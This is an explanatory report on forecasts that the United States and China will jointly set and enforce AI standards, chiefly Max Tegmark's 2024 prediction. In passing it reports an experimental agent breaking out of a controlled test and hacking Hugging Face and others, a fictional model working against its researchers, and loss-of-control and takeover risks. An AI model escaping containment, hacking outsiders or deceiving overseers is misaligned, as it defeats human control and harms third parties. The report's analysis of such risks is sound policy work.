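# Predictions that the United States and China will jointly set and enforce AI standards

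## What would it mean for major powers to set and enforce AI standards together?

International AI standards are rules or tests that more than one government applies to the development or use of artificial intelligence. Several prominent people in AI safety, the field that works on preventing serious harm from AI, expect the United States and China to restrain the most dangerous systems and then press the same rules on other countries. The physicist Max Tegmark made the clearest such forecast in November 2024. Judging these forecasts requires clear definitions, because "cooperate on AI" can mean holding a meeting in Geneva or inspecting each other's data centres.

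### Why the United States and China

Building a leading AI model takes very large numbers of specialised chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate where these chips went. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips China makes itself), and less than a fifth in all other countries combined.

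The models show a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and no more than one from any other country. The list is hand-picked and incomplete, but China has six times as many entries as South Korea. Rules that bound companies in the United States and China would therefore reach almost everyone who can now build a frontier model.

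The two countries are not equals in AI, though. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, or seven on average. More recent estimates differ. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. In October, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models only 3% behind on benchmark scores, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. A month later, after Washington tightened its rules on renting chips abroad, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave an estimate of up to nine months.

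These figures conflict less than they seem to. The 3% figure comes from a single leaderboard on which the top six models are within about two points of one another, so a small difference in score can mean a long lag in time. Only three of the top fifteen models on it were Chinese. Most of the evidence points to a lag of six to nine months. The lag matters for standards because a limit that freezes development also keeps the leading country ahead.

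A rule that applied only within the United States and China would not cover chipmaking in Taiwan or the use of downloaded AI models in other countries. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish "open-weight" models, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run.

### The systems in question

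Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems from 0% to 100% using the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has spoken of a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which is much more than any one adult can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes both definitions, partly on the ground that human thinking is not general. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Whether a forecast that two countries will act "before AGI" comes true could therefore depend on the definition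 used.

Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, but the term gained a second use in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, after that month's summit, the White House said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". An official "super intelligence" meeting may therefore deal with ordinary AI.

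A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes every few months, so a rule that defines the frontier with fixed numbers will soon cover ordinary products unless someone keeps revising it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Some think it could end in human extinction, and others think AI systems will never have the abilities it would require. Misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, is a separate danger, but governments often discuss the two together, and the same safety test may be relevant to both.

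### What counts as a standard

People use "standard" to mean a technical test, a legal duty or a limit on development, which require very different things of a company.

A technical test measures what a model can do. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of benchmarks, but the results did not require anyone to do anything. Guidance can also be non-binding. The main American framework for managing AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary, and Camp and Bachman (2025) add in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it gives limited help in dealing with the risks it identifies.

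A legal duty requires a company to do something, such as run a test, publish the result or obtain a licence. China licenses certain AI systems, while the American approach relies more on prohibitions, according to earlier research reviewed in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025).

A limit on development forbids companies from building certain kinds of systems or exceeding a certain level of capability. In a 2023 open letter, more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders called for one such limit, a pause in training advanced systems to give time for shared safety measures. A moratorium is an agreed halt that lasts until the parties meet a stated condition.

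Tests, duties and limits can build on one another. Suppose experts agree on a test of whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. One law might require every developer to run the test before releasing a model. A stricter law might forbid developers from releasing any model that fails, or even from training it further.

### The degrees of cooperation

Governments can apply such measures together to varying degrees. The options can be roughly ordered by how much each government restricts itself and others.

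| Degree | What the governments do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Official talks | Their representatives meet to discuss AI | American and Chinese officials held their first formal AI dialogue in Geneva in 2024 (Camp and Bachman) |
| 2. Shared declaration | They state a common position, with no means of checking it | Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 (Siddiqui and colleagues) |
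| 3. Parallel standards | Each adopts rules for its own companies, without any agreement between them | NIST's framework and a Chinese safety standard, TC260-003, both call for openness towards users (Siddiqui and colleagues) |
| 4. Joint test or threshold | They agree to measure models in the same way, or to draw the line at the same place | The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model before its release in 2024 |
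| 5. Binding, verified agreement | They accept legal obligations and let the other side check | The United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles in 1987 and inspected each other's sites |
| 6. Joint enforcement on third countries | They press the rules on states outside the agreement | The United States and China both voted for United Nations sanctions on North Korea after its nuclear test of 2006 |

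The examples for the two highest degrees come from nuclear weapons. Similar arrangements may not be possible for AI, because missiles are much easier to count than training runs.

An agreement between presidents can rank low on this scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, so the agreement counts as a shared declaration. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" described in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) counts as official talks.

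Parallel standards are hard to classify as joint, since two countries can arrive at them without ever speaking to each other. But they may change what companies do far more than a declaration would. It is also hard to say when two sets of rules are similar enough to count as parallel. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents, from government policies to company papers, and graded how much the two countries' views overlapped. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But they compared wording, and two documents can use "transparency" for different requirements on developers. They also collected the documents in April 2024, before President Trump rescinded the Biden executive order on AI, which was the basis for much of the American side of the comparison.

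Only commitments by governments count on this scale. Diplomats call talks between government representatives Track 1 and unofficial talks between experts Track 2, and the unofficial talks often go further. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track 2 series, scientists from both countries proposed specific "red lines", including bans on AI systems that copy themselves without human approval or deceive regulators, but these proposals did not bind either government. Company pledges don't commit governments either. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' pledges, but China did not join the governments' statement.

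Governments also don't have to go through these stages one at a time. In Tegmark's forecast, for instance, each country acts in its own interest, and both then press other countries to adopt the rules. That would combine parallel standards with enforcement, without necessarily requiring a treaty.

### Predictions, proposals, hopes and conditional forecasts

Much writing about AI treaties comes from people who want one, and it mixes claims about what will happen with claims about what ought to. Four invented sentences show the difference:

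- Prediction: "The United States and China will sign a treaty limiting frontier models by the end of 2030."
- Proposal: "The United States and China should sign a treaty limiting frontier models by the end of 2030."
- Hope: "With luck, the United States and China may yet sign a treaty limiting frontier models by the end of 2030."
- Conditional forecast: "If an AI system causes a disaster that kills thousands of people before 2029, the United States and China will sign a treaty limiting frontier models by the end of 2030."

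Suppose that 2030 ends with no treaty and no disaster. Only the prediction would have been wrong, so someone who had classified all four statements as predictions would count three failures too many. The proposal may have been excellent advice that nobody took. The hope would be unfulfilled, but whoever voiced it never claimed that a treaty was likely. The conditional forecast would remain untested because its condition was never met.

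The same careless scorer would also err if the two countries signed a treaty in 2029, again without a disaster. The scorer would record four successes and credit the proposal's author with foresight for wanting something that then happened, even though the conditional forecast would still be untested. Over many statements, a track record scored this way measures how often people got what they asked for and gives little evidence of how well they foresaw events.

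Real statements are harder to sort than invented ones. An advocate may write "will" to make an outcome seem inevitable, and a cautious forecaster may write "could" about something they think is probable. Conditional forecasts are especially easy to misread, because readers tend to remember the outcome and forget the condition. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that the lead of American companies over Chinese ones limits how far democracies can slow AI development. "If we slow down by more than this amount", Amodei wrote, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. This is a forecast of what would follow from too great a slowdown, not a prediction that China will take the lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Without an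 agreed measure of the lead, it would be hard to tell whether a slowdown had met Amodei's condition. A reader who used the 3% figure would place the limit very differently from one who used nine months.

### What makes a prediction checkable

A prediction is checkable if people who disagree about its subject could still agree afterwards on whether it came true. It needs a date, a named outcome and resolution criteria, which are the written conditions for judging the prediction right or wrong.

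"The United States and China will soon cooperate on AI safety" has none of these. Depending on how strictly it is read, it has been true since the Geneva talks of 2024 or could stay false for decades, so it can never be clearly proved wrong. A more precise prediction is that, by 31 December 2028, the United States and China will have agreed on a common test that developers in both countries must run on frontier models before release. This has a date and a specific outcome, which is at the fourth degree of the scale and has a legal duty attached.

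Such a prediction still needs criteria. They must specify whether a statement by one government is enough or both must confirm it, who determines which models are at the frontier, and whether the test must be in use by the deadline or only agreed on paper. These details can decide the result of a question such as whether the two countries would agree by the end of 2026 to keep humans in charge of military AI. Bessent's television interview in November would settle it as "yes" if the criteria accepted a senior official's word, but not if they required a joint text. If they required a way of monitoring compliance, nothing either government has published so far would be enough. The outcome itself is also vague, because the promise covers "major" military operations and, as TechRadar points out, the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major.

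Strict criteria can also make a forecast count as wrong when most of what its author expected has happened. For example, both countries might pass laws that require the same test without ever agreeing to do so, and the forecast about a common test would then fail. Forecasters can address this by writing a separate forecast for parallel standards before anyone knows whose prediction each interpretation would favor.

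## What did Max Tegmark predict, and what does his argument rest on?

Max Tegmark is a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 open letter that called for a pause. In an essay, a conference talk and two interviews in late 2024, he predicted that the United States and China would each restrain their own AI companies for selfish reasons, and would then press the rest of the world to do the same.

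### The forecast

In his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark attacks what Dario Amodei calls the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies builds powerful AI quickly, keeps chips from its rivals and uses its lead to win other countries over. Tegmark thinks this would start a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he argues that both sides in a suicide race would lose massively once either built AGI, because researchers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. By AGI he means AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people.

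He proposes that countries develop "tool AI" instead, meaning systems that people can control and use for specific goals. Companies could sell any AI tool that met national safety standards, much as they can sell a drug once the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. They would have to supply evidence of safety, which would have to be quantitative for dangerous products. Tegmark says jet engines, for example, must have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. AGI would have to wait until someone could offer a comparable guarantee, which nobody can do now.

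Together, the essay and the interviews give this order of events:

1. Each government realises that an AGI nobody can control would end its own power.
2. Each imposes safety standards on its own companies, as it already does for medicines and aircraft, without any deal with the other.
3. The two governments then start to worry about everyone else. In the essay, the worry is that AI companies will escape the rules by moving to countries with weak or corrupt governments. In the interviews, it is that a country such as North Korea will build AGI itself.
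4. They push the rest of the world into a moratorium on AGI, which lasts until someone has solved the control problem.

Tegmark's essay is mainly a proposal, which he introduces as what he advocates. It also forecasts that international coordination will probably follow once the main countries have national standards. He made a plainer prediction in a talk in Lisbon in November 2024, which the organiser, Web Summit, reported in *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*. He said that both governments "will realise" they must stop their own companies from losing control, and added, "Then they'll push the rest of the world to sign an AGI moratorium treaty".

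At the same event he told Euronews that national standards in both countries were his "vision for success", though he was also "quite optimistic" about getting standards globally (Davies, *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*). The American broadcaster CNBC also interviewed him that month, and its article survives in a repost, Newsio's *China's AI balancing act*, which presents the sequence as his "optimistic path forward". So within a few weeks he had described the same events as something that will happen and as something he hopes for. A fair scorer should hold him to the Lisbon version, while remembering that he made it on stage in answer to a moderator's question. He did not date any of the four.

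### Why Tegmark thinks no deal is needed

When readers of the essay asked about cooperation between the two governments, Tegmark replied in the comments that each had its own reason to hold back, and that it was a mistake to assume either would do so only because of an agreement. He argued that the United States has no interest in letting an American company build something that disempowers it, and that the Chinese Communist Party has no interest in letting a Chinese company disempower the Party. He told CNBC that China would have this incentive "even if the U.S. didn't exist".

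If Tegmark is right, neither government has to check that the other is keeping its word, which is a large obstacle under an agreement. A government that stops its own companies from building an uncontrollable machine is protected from those companies whatever its rival does.

But a Chinese ban on AGI protects China only from Chinese companies, and won't help if an American developer loses control of an AGI. Tegmark answers that joining the race wouldn't help either, because whoever finishes first loses control. That follows if leaders are sure that nobody could control the result. A leader who sees a fair chance of controlling it may prefer to be first, and how large that chance must be depends on what each side stands to win and lose. An older South China Morning Post opinion piece, *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, starts from the same fear for Party rule but reaches the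 opposite conclusion. It argues that because other countries are racing, Beijing must compete "even at the risk of unleashing a power it cannot control".

People may also fear the rival country more than they fear AGI. A commenter on the essay suggested that Amodei thinks permanent authoritarian rule is much more likely than human extinction. Tegmark answered that even someone with those beliefs would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He wrote that both countries could keep improving tools they do control, and nuclear deterrence would still stop either from trying to conquer the other. He assumes, without showing it, that no controllable tool will ever be good enough to overcome the other side's deterrent.

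Tegmark wrote that the two governments had not yet acted on their interests because their leaders "still haven't fully understood the game theory payout matrix", meaning what each side gets from each combination of choices. He blamed this on a well-funded disinformation campaign, which he compared with those for tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol. His forecast therefore depends heavily on leaders changing their minds.

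### Premise one: leaders will believe that nobody can control AGI

Tegmark's incentives work only if leaders believe that their country would gain nothing by developing the technology first. Worry about AI is not enough, because a president can think it extremely dangerous and still believe that his own country's engineers will keep it under control.

In a late 2025 debate, which the podcast The Cognitive Revolution carried in its episode *Superintelligence*, Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments leave superintelligence unregulated. He cited a calculation he had made with three MIT students about recursive scalable oversight, a popular idea for controlling superintelligence in which people use AI systems to supervise successively stronger ones. He said the method failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. That figure applies to one method, so it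 cannot show that every method would fail.

Tegmark, the argument's best-known advocate, did not persuade his opponent in the debate, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball put the chance of doom at 0.01%, and later said he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. He thought that if a model seemed able to overthrow the government, its developer would decline to release it and would probably contact the federal government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have released it either if they had known about the harm.

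In September 2026 Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that whoever wins AI wins, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. But in November he said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). Tegmark had told Davies in 2024 that a lot would depend on whether Trump listened more to Elon Musk or to his party's instinct against regulation.

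Chinese leaders have come closer to Tegmark's view. Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, and at the White House in September he asked for AI to stay "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs notes that the China scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. However, some readers took the warning as the journal's own opinion, and it did not include a call to slow down.

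Not every senior official has the same priorities. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI's dangers that put social stability first and cyberthreats second. Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that the essay does not mention human extinction. Xi's phrase also fits two different policies, since a government that wants AI under human control might forbid AGI, or it might build AGI and try to control it.

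### The Musk anecdote and the precedent of the internet

Tegmark told CNBC that Musk had described to him a "high level meeting" with Chinese government officials in early 2023, at which Musk told them that if someone built AGI, the superintelligence, rather than the Communist Party, would control China. Some of the officials "really hadn't thought about that", Tegmark said, and less than a month later China issued its first AI regulations.

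This is weak evidence. Tegmark was not at the meeting and repeats what Musk told him. CNBC contacted the Chinese foreign ministry and Tesla about it, but its article includes no response from either. When Tegmark told the story again in the 2025 debate, the gap had become "within a month or so".

The regulations were also not China's first. Since 2022, Chinese technology companies have had to give the government details of certain algorithms, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). Tegmark seems to mean the rules on generative AI, which China's internet regulator published in draft in April 2023 and in final form that July, according to the timeline in MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. They built on existing rules about synthetic content. Musk might have hurried the draft along, but only if he met the officials before it came out. Even then, the draft reflected the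 regulator's concern with online content and had little to do with machines seizing power. At most, the anecdote shows that some officials took the idea seriously when Musk raised it with them in person.

Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, told CNBC that she would not count on China to limit its own AI out of fear for Party rule. "Similar predictions were made about the internet, they all proved to be false," she said. She expected China to try to dominate AGI while building rules to limit what it may do at home.

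Tegmark could reply that the comparison fails because censors can block a website, but the rules Schaefer describes could not constrain an AGI that nobody can control. Her forecast assumes that the Party could control AGI, which is the point in dispute. Her objection is still a good one as a forecast of what Chinese leaders will believe. They heard that the internet would weaken the Party, but they censored it and kept power, so they have a reason to expect the same of AGI, even if they turn out to be wrong. Later in the same article, Schaefer was more hopeful, saying that countries would "ideally" regulate themselves together once the dangers of competition exceeded the rewards.

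### Premise two: they will believe it in time

In the essay, Tegmark says the date of AGI is irrelevant to his argument, because he claims only that AGI will probably arrive before anyone can control it. The date does matter to the forecast, though, because leaders who become convinced a year too late will not prevent anything.

There may be little time left before AGI arrives. In a July 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark said that AGI did not yet exist but that most heads of AI companies expected it within about two years. He also cited a paper he co-wrote that scored GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%.

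Tegmark's comparison with tobacco also counts against his prediction. Cigarettes and leaded petrol stayed on sale for decades after scientists first warned about them. If AI companies' lobbying works as well as he says, it isn't obvious why governments would see through it within a few years.

A frightening incident could speed up joint standards, and one happened that same month. OpenAI disclosed that an experimental agent had broken out of what was meant to be a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, and several others. Tegmark called it a "canary in the coal mine". Asked about it, Trump said the government was looking at controls, then added that he did not want to restrict the companies and come second to China. This was only one incident, and a harmless one, but it did not create the pressure for joint standards that the forecast depends on.

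### Premise three: national rules will bind the strongest developers

The comparison with medicines and aircraft suggests an inspection before sale. OpenAI's runaway agent was never on sale, so a rule about products would not have covered it. Tegmark allows for this in his essay, writing that rules for potentially uncontrollable AGI should apply during development, as they do for biological research that could cause a pandemic. Regulators would then need to see what a company is doing with its unreleased models and have the power to stop it.

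China has the stronger record of stopping companies. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) recounts that when Jack Ma's financial firm Ant Group grew too powerful, regulators blocked its sale of shares and forced it to restructure. Public chatbots and the models behind them must also pass a government review, which MERICS describes as a licensing regime in practice.

But while Beijing can intervene in technology companies, its restraints may not last. Carnegie Endowment's *China’s AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a cycle in which Beijing reasserted control over these companies from 2020 to late 2022, then relaxed it to promote growth. Chinese laboratories also openly discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. jacquesthibs reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tegmark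 said in July 2026 that nobody should be allowed to do this. He also said that the Chinese government would never tolerate a company making a new species that could overthrow it. Either Beijing doesn't see Zhipu's plan as that kind of danger, or it has not yet decided to act.

Tegmark often complains that American law regulates sandwiches more strictly than AI. In September 2026, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned that rushing safeguards into law would make the United States lose the race to China. California does have a law that covers the danger Tegmark has in mind, but it mainly requires companies to plan for the possibility that an AI system could exceed human control. China can block a model through its review process, but Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told The Star that the country's rules focus more on information control and data protection.

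Ball also objected in the debate that a law against superintelligence has to define it, and a careless definition could ban systems that would speed up science without threatening anyone. Tegmark answered that the law need not mention superintelligence. It could list the harms society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons or overthrowing the government, and require each company to show that its product won't cause them. Regulators would still have to decide what evidence is good enough, and nobody yet knows how to produce such evidence for a system more capable than its examiners.

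### Premise four: both will want the same thing from other countries

Tegmark gives two reasons why the United States and China would seek international standards if both adopted strict rules. Shared standards would make it easier for their companies to export, and companies could no longer avoid the rules by moving. These reasons don't establish which standards the world should adopt or who should write them.

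The two governments disagree on that. At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Earlier that year, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Schaefer told CNBC that some Chinese policymakers would prefer a United Nations body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

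The United States and China may also want different things for poorer countries. Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, has said that the two should work together to close the gap between countries with powerful AI and those without. This could fit with Tegmark's plan if they shared tool AI and forbade only AGI. It would be much harder to reconcile with what his essay calls "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world", especially if other countries suspected that the limits were meant to keep them behind. China's government already sees calls to slow AI development as an American attempt to assert technological dominance, the Carnegie scholar Leia Wang told CBS News.

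Tegmark's example of North Korea is an easy case for this premise because neither the United States nor China would want it to have AGI. They would find it harder to agree about an American ally or a Chinese partner.

### How the forecast has changed

But within days of the Lisbon talk, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) responded that this too would be a suicide race.

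He has since repeated the forecast without withdrawing any of its steps. In the late 2025 debate he said China would "absolutely not" let anyone build superintelligence, and that he thought the same would happen in the United States. He also distinguished two races that he thinks people confuse, one for economic and military dominance, which a country wins with powerful tools it can control, and another to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. This answers the complaint that restraint means surrender, since a country can stay out of the second race and still try to win the first.

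By then he had also begun to explain what would change leaders' minds. He expected national security officials to notice that AI companies were planning something that could overthrow a government, and to treat it like any other threat. He told a panel on Capitol Hill in late April 2026 that incentives would align "once it becomes better known in the national security circles", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Senator Sanders had invited Xue and another Chinese researcher, Zeng Yi, and both agreed that AI posed serious risks and that the two countries should work together on safety. They advise the Chinese government but do not speak for it, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Beijing would sign.

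Tegmark's forecast has nevertheless shifted in ways that make it harder to score. In 2024 he spoke of a moratorium on AGI. In October 2025 his institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific agreement on safety. Superintelligence is a higher threshold than AGI, so countries could build AGI and still satisfy the newer demand.

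His historical examples have changed too. The essay relied on drug and aircraft safety, where each country acted alone. In 2026 he compared AI with the nuclear diplomacy of Reagan and Gorbachev, and of Carter and Brezhnev. As he says, those leaders shared an interest in avoiding nuclear war, but they limited their weapons through negotiated agreements. If AI is like that, the two countries may need a deal before either restrains itself.

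In July 2026 Tegmark told Democracy Now! that agreements with China would be "quite easy" as soon as there was real political will to regulate AI. In the same interview he said it was a mistake to ask what will happen, because people should ask what they want to happen. That is a reasonable view for a campaigner, but nobody can score it as a forecast. He was gloomier in an interview with the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera that autumn. According to the Greek summary in Newsbomb's *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου»*, he said that loss of control had already happened because the companies are caught in a competition none of them can leave, and that the rest of the world has to help them out of it.

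### Turning it into checkable claims

Tegmark's sequence can be split into four claims that could turn out right or wrong. The deadlines and criteria below are not his.

| Claim | What would make it true | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| National standards | Both countries have binding rules that forbid a company to release a frontier model until it has shown a regulator that it can keep the model under control | 31 December 2027, or the arrival of AGI if that comes first |
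| No deal | Neither government adopted its rule to carry out an agreement with the other | The day the second country's rule takes effect |
| Joint pressure | Both governments press at least one third country to accept the same limit, through sanctions, trade conditions or a jointly sponsored United Nations resolution | Five years after the second country's rule takes effect |
| Moratorium | The United States, China and at least 50 other states sign a treaty that forbids building AGI until its parties agree that the control problem is solved | The same |

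The 2027 date comes from Tegmark's remark in late 2025 that humanity probably had to choose its path "within the next year or two". He was saying when people must decide, without promising that they would, so a generous scorer might allow longer. The arrival of AGI is a firmer limit, because the forecast fails if a company builds it before the rules exist, whatever the year.

China's existing review does not clearly meet the first claim in the table, which requires evidence about control. It would arguably meet a looser version that required only government approval before release.

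The treaty would need a way to end. Zeng told the Capitol Hill panel that AI with a mathematical proof of complete safety may be impossible. Tegmark asks only for a numerical limit on the risk, like those for aircraft and reactors, but he has not said how low it should be. Two governments could therefore sign the same moratorium with one expecting it to last five years and the other forever.

The claims also depend on one another. If each had a 70% chance of coming true, given that the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would have about a 24% chance.

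## What have other AI safety figures forecast, for and against cooperation?

Tegmark expects both governments to hold back before anyone builds AGI because they fear losing control. Other forecasters in the field mostly agree that the danger is real, but many doubt that this fear will outweigh the wish to win. Several expect a deal for other reasons, such as one country's victory or the threat of war.

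### Hinton on takeover and weapons

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has made the forecast closest to Tegmark's. He expects governments to cooperate on the dangers where their interests align. They will work together to stop AI from taking over from people, he thinks, because none of them wants that to happen. He expects no cooperation on autonomous weapons or hacking tools, which many governments want to use on one another.

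He was less sure at first. In May 2023, days after announcing that he was leaving Google, he told a conference that it was naive to expect anyone to stop developing AI, because companies compete and so do the United States and China. He was more hopeful about cooperation to prevent an AI takeover, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He said everyone was in the same boat, so "we all ought to be able to cooperate on trying to stop it". He was describing what should be possible, so it would be unfair to score this as a prediction.

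By July 2025, Hinton was forecasting that countries would cooperate on preventing an AI takeover. He told the Chinese news service Yicai at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that any country which found a good way to do this "would be very happy to share it with other countries", according to Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. In his speech there, he said he thought countries were unlikely to cooperate on cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons or fake videos that manipulate public opinion, according to RT's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*. He also proposed that each country do its own research on making AI benevolent and share the results with the others through a network of institutions.

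Hinton predicts much less than Tegmark does. Two governments could share every safety method they find and still build more powerful systems as fast as they can. Sharing methods wouldn't require either government to follow a rule, so it falls short of even a parallel standard. For a moratorium, they would also have to agree to wait until a safety method exists, and Hinton's reasoning about shared interests doesn't show that they would agree to that.

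It also assumes that sharing a safety method gives away nothing else of value. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, developed the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model. Christiano was interested in safety, but the technique also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A government that found something comparable might hesitate to share it with a rival.

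Hinton's preferred method is to give AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. If scientists in the United States or China worked out how to do that, it might lead to real international cooperation, according to GZERO Media's (2025) summary of a December 2025 interview. Nobody knows how to do it yet, so this cooperation would depend on a scientific discovery.

Some people who work on US-China relations would start with different risks. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a grand agreement or coordinated slowdown might be the wrong way to approach Chinese companies and officials. Ng saw easier gains in sharing good cybersecurity practice and keeping AI out of the hands of terrorists. This view is compatible with Hinton's apparently opposite forecast, because Hinton was talking about attacks that governments want to carry out,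 while Ng was talking about attacks that both governments want to stop.

In November 2026, Trump and Xi promised to keep humans in military decisions, which has been the one small test so far of the pessimistic half of Hinton's forecast. If the two governments turn that promise into a verifiable limit on weapons, Hinton will have been too pessimistic.

#### Waiting for a Chernobyl

Hinton has since added a condition to the hopeful half of his forecast. He told The Guardian in November 2026 that AI's "Chernobyl" could come that year or the next, according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026). He had in mind a worldwide power cut caused by an AI attack, or a hack that shuts down the global payments system for a week. He said the world would recover and its leaders, except for Trump, would finally come to their senses.

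This forecast is weaker than the one Hinton gave in Shanghai, where he seemed to treat a shared interest as enough. He now says leaders also need a shock, and he makes an exception for Trump, who is one of the two leaders who matter most and whose term runs until January 2029. Taken literally, his forecast allows for a disaster in 2027 that changes the minds of leaders in China, Britain and India but produces no agreement with the United States for another year or more.

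Hinton also fears that there isn't much time. On 11 November he said he would pass on a warning from Christiano, now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, to a group of government leaders that Friday. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026), Hinton took Christiano to be saying that AI could take over within the next 18 months. Christiano's own figures were more qualified. He put the odds of a takeover at something like a coin flip if laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes, and in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%.

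In an October 2022 post, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued against relying on a shock to make governments act. He pointed to the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people and showed everyone what a new virus can do. Governments still did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, and he expected them to handle an AI accident no better.

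Chernobyl gives some support to each side. Within five months of the explosion in 1986, governments, including Cold War enemies, had negotiated two conventions in which they promised to tell one another about nuclear accidents and to help when one happened. But the conventions did not limit what anyone could build. If AI follows the same pattern, a disaster might well produce hotlines and emergency assistance but not a moratorium.

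### The treaty in *AI 2027*

The most detailed account of an American-Chinese AI treaty is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes how AI might develop once companies use it to automate their own research. An American company, OpenBrain, leads, and a Chinese company, DeepCent, follows a few months behind with the help of a stolen model. In late 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best system is working against them. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to carry on. The story has one ending for each decision, and both include a treaty with China.

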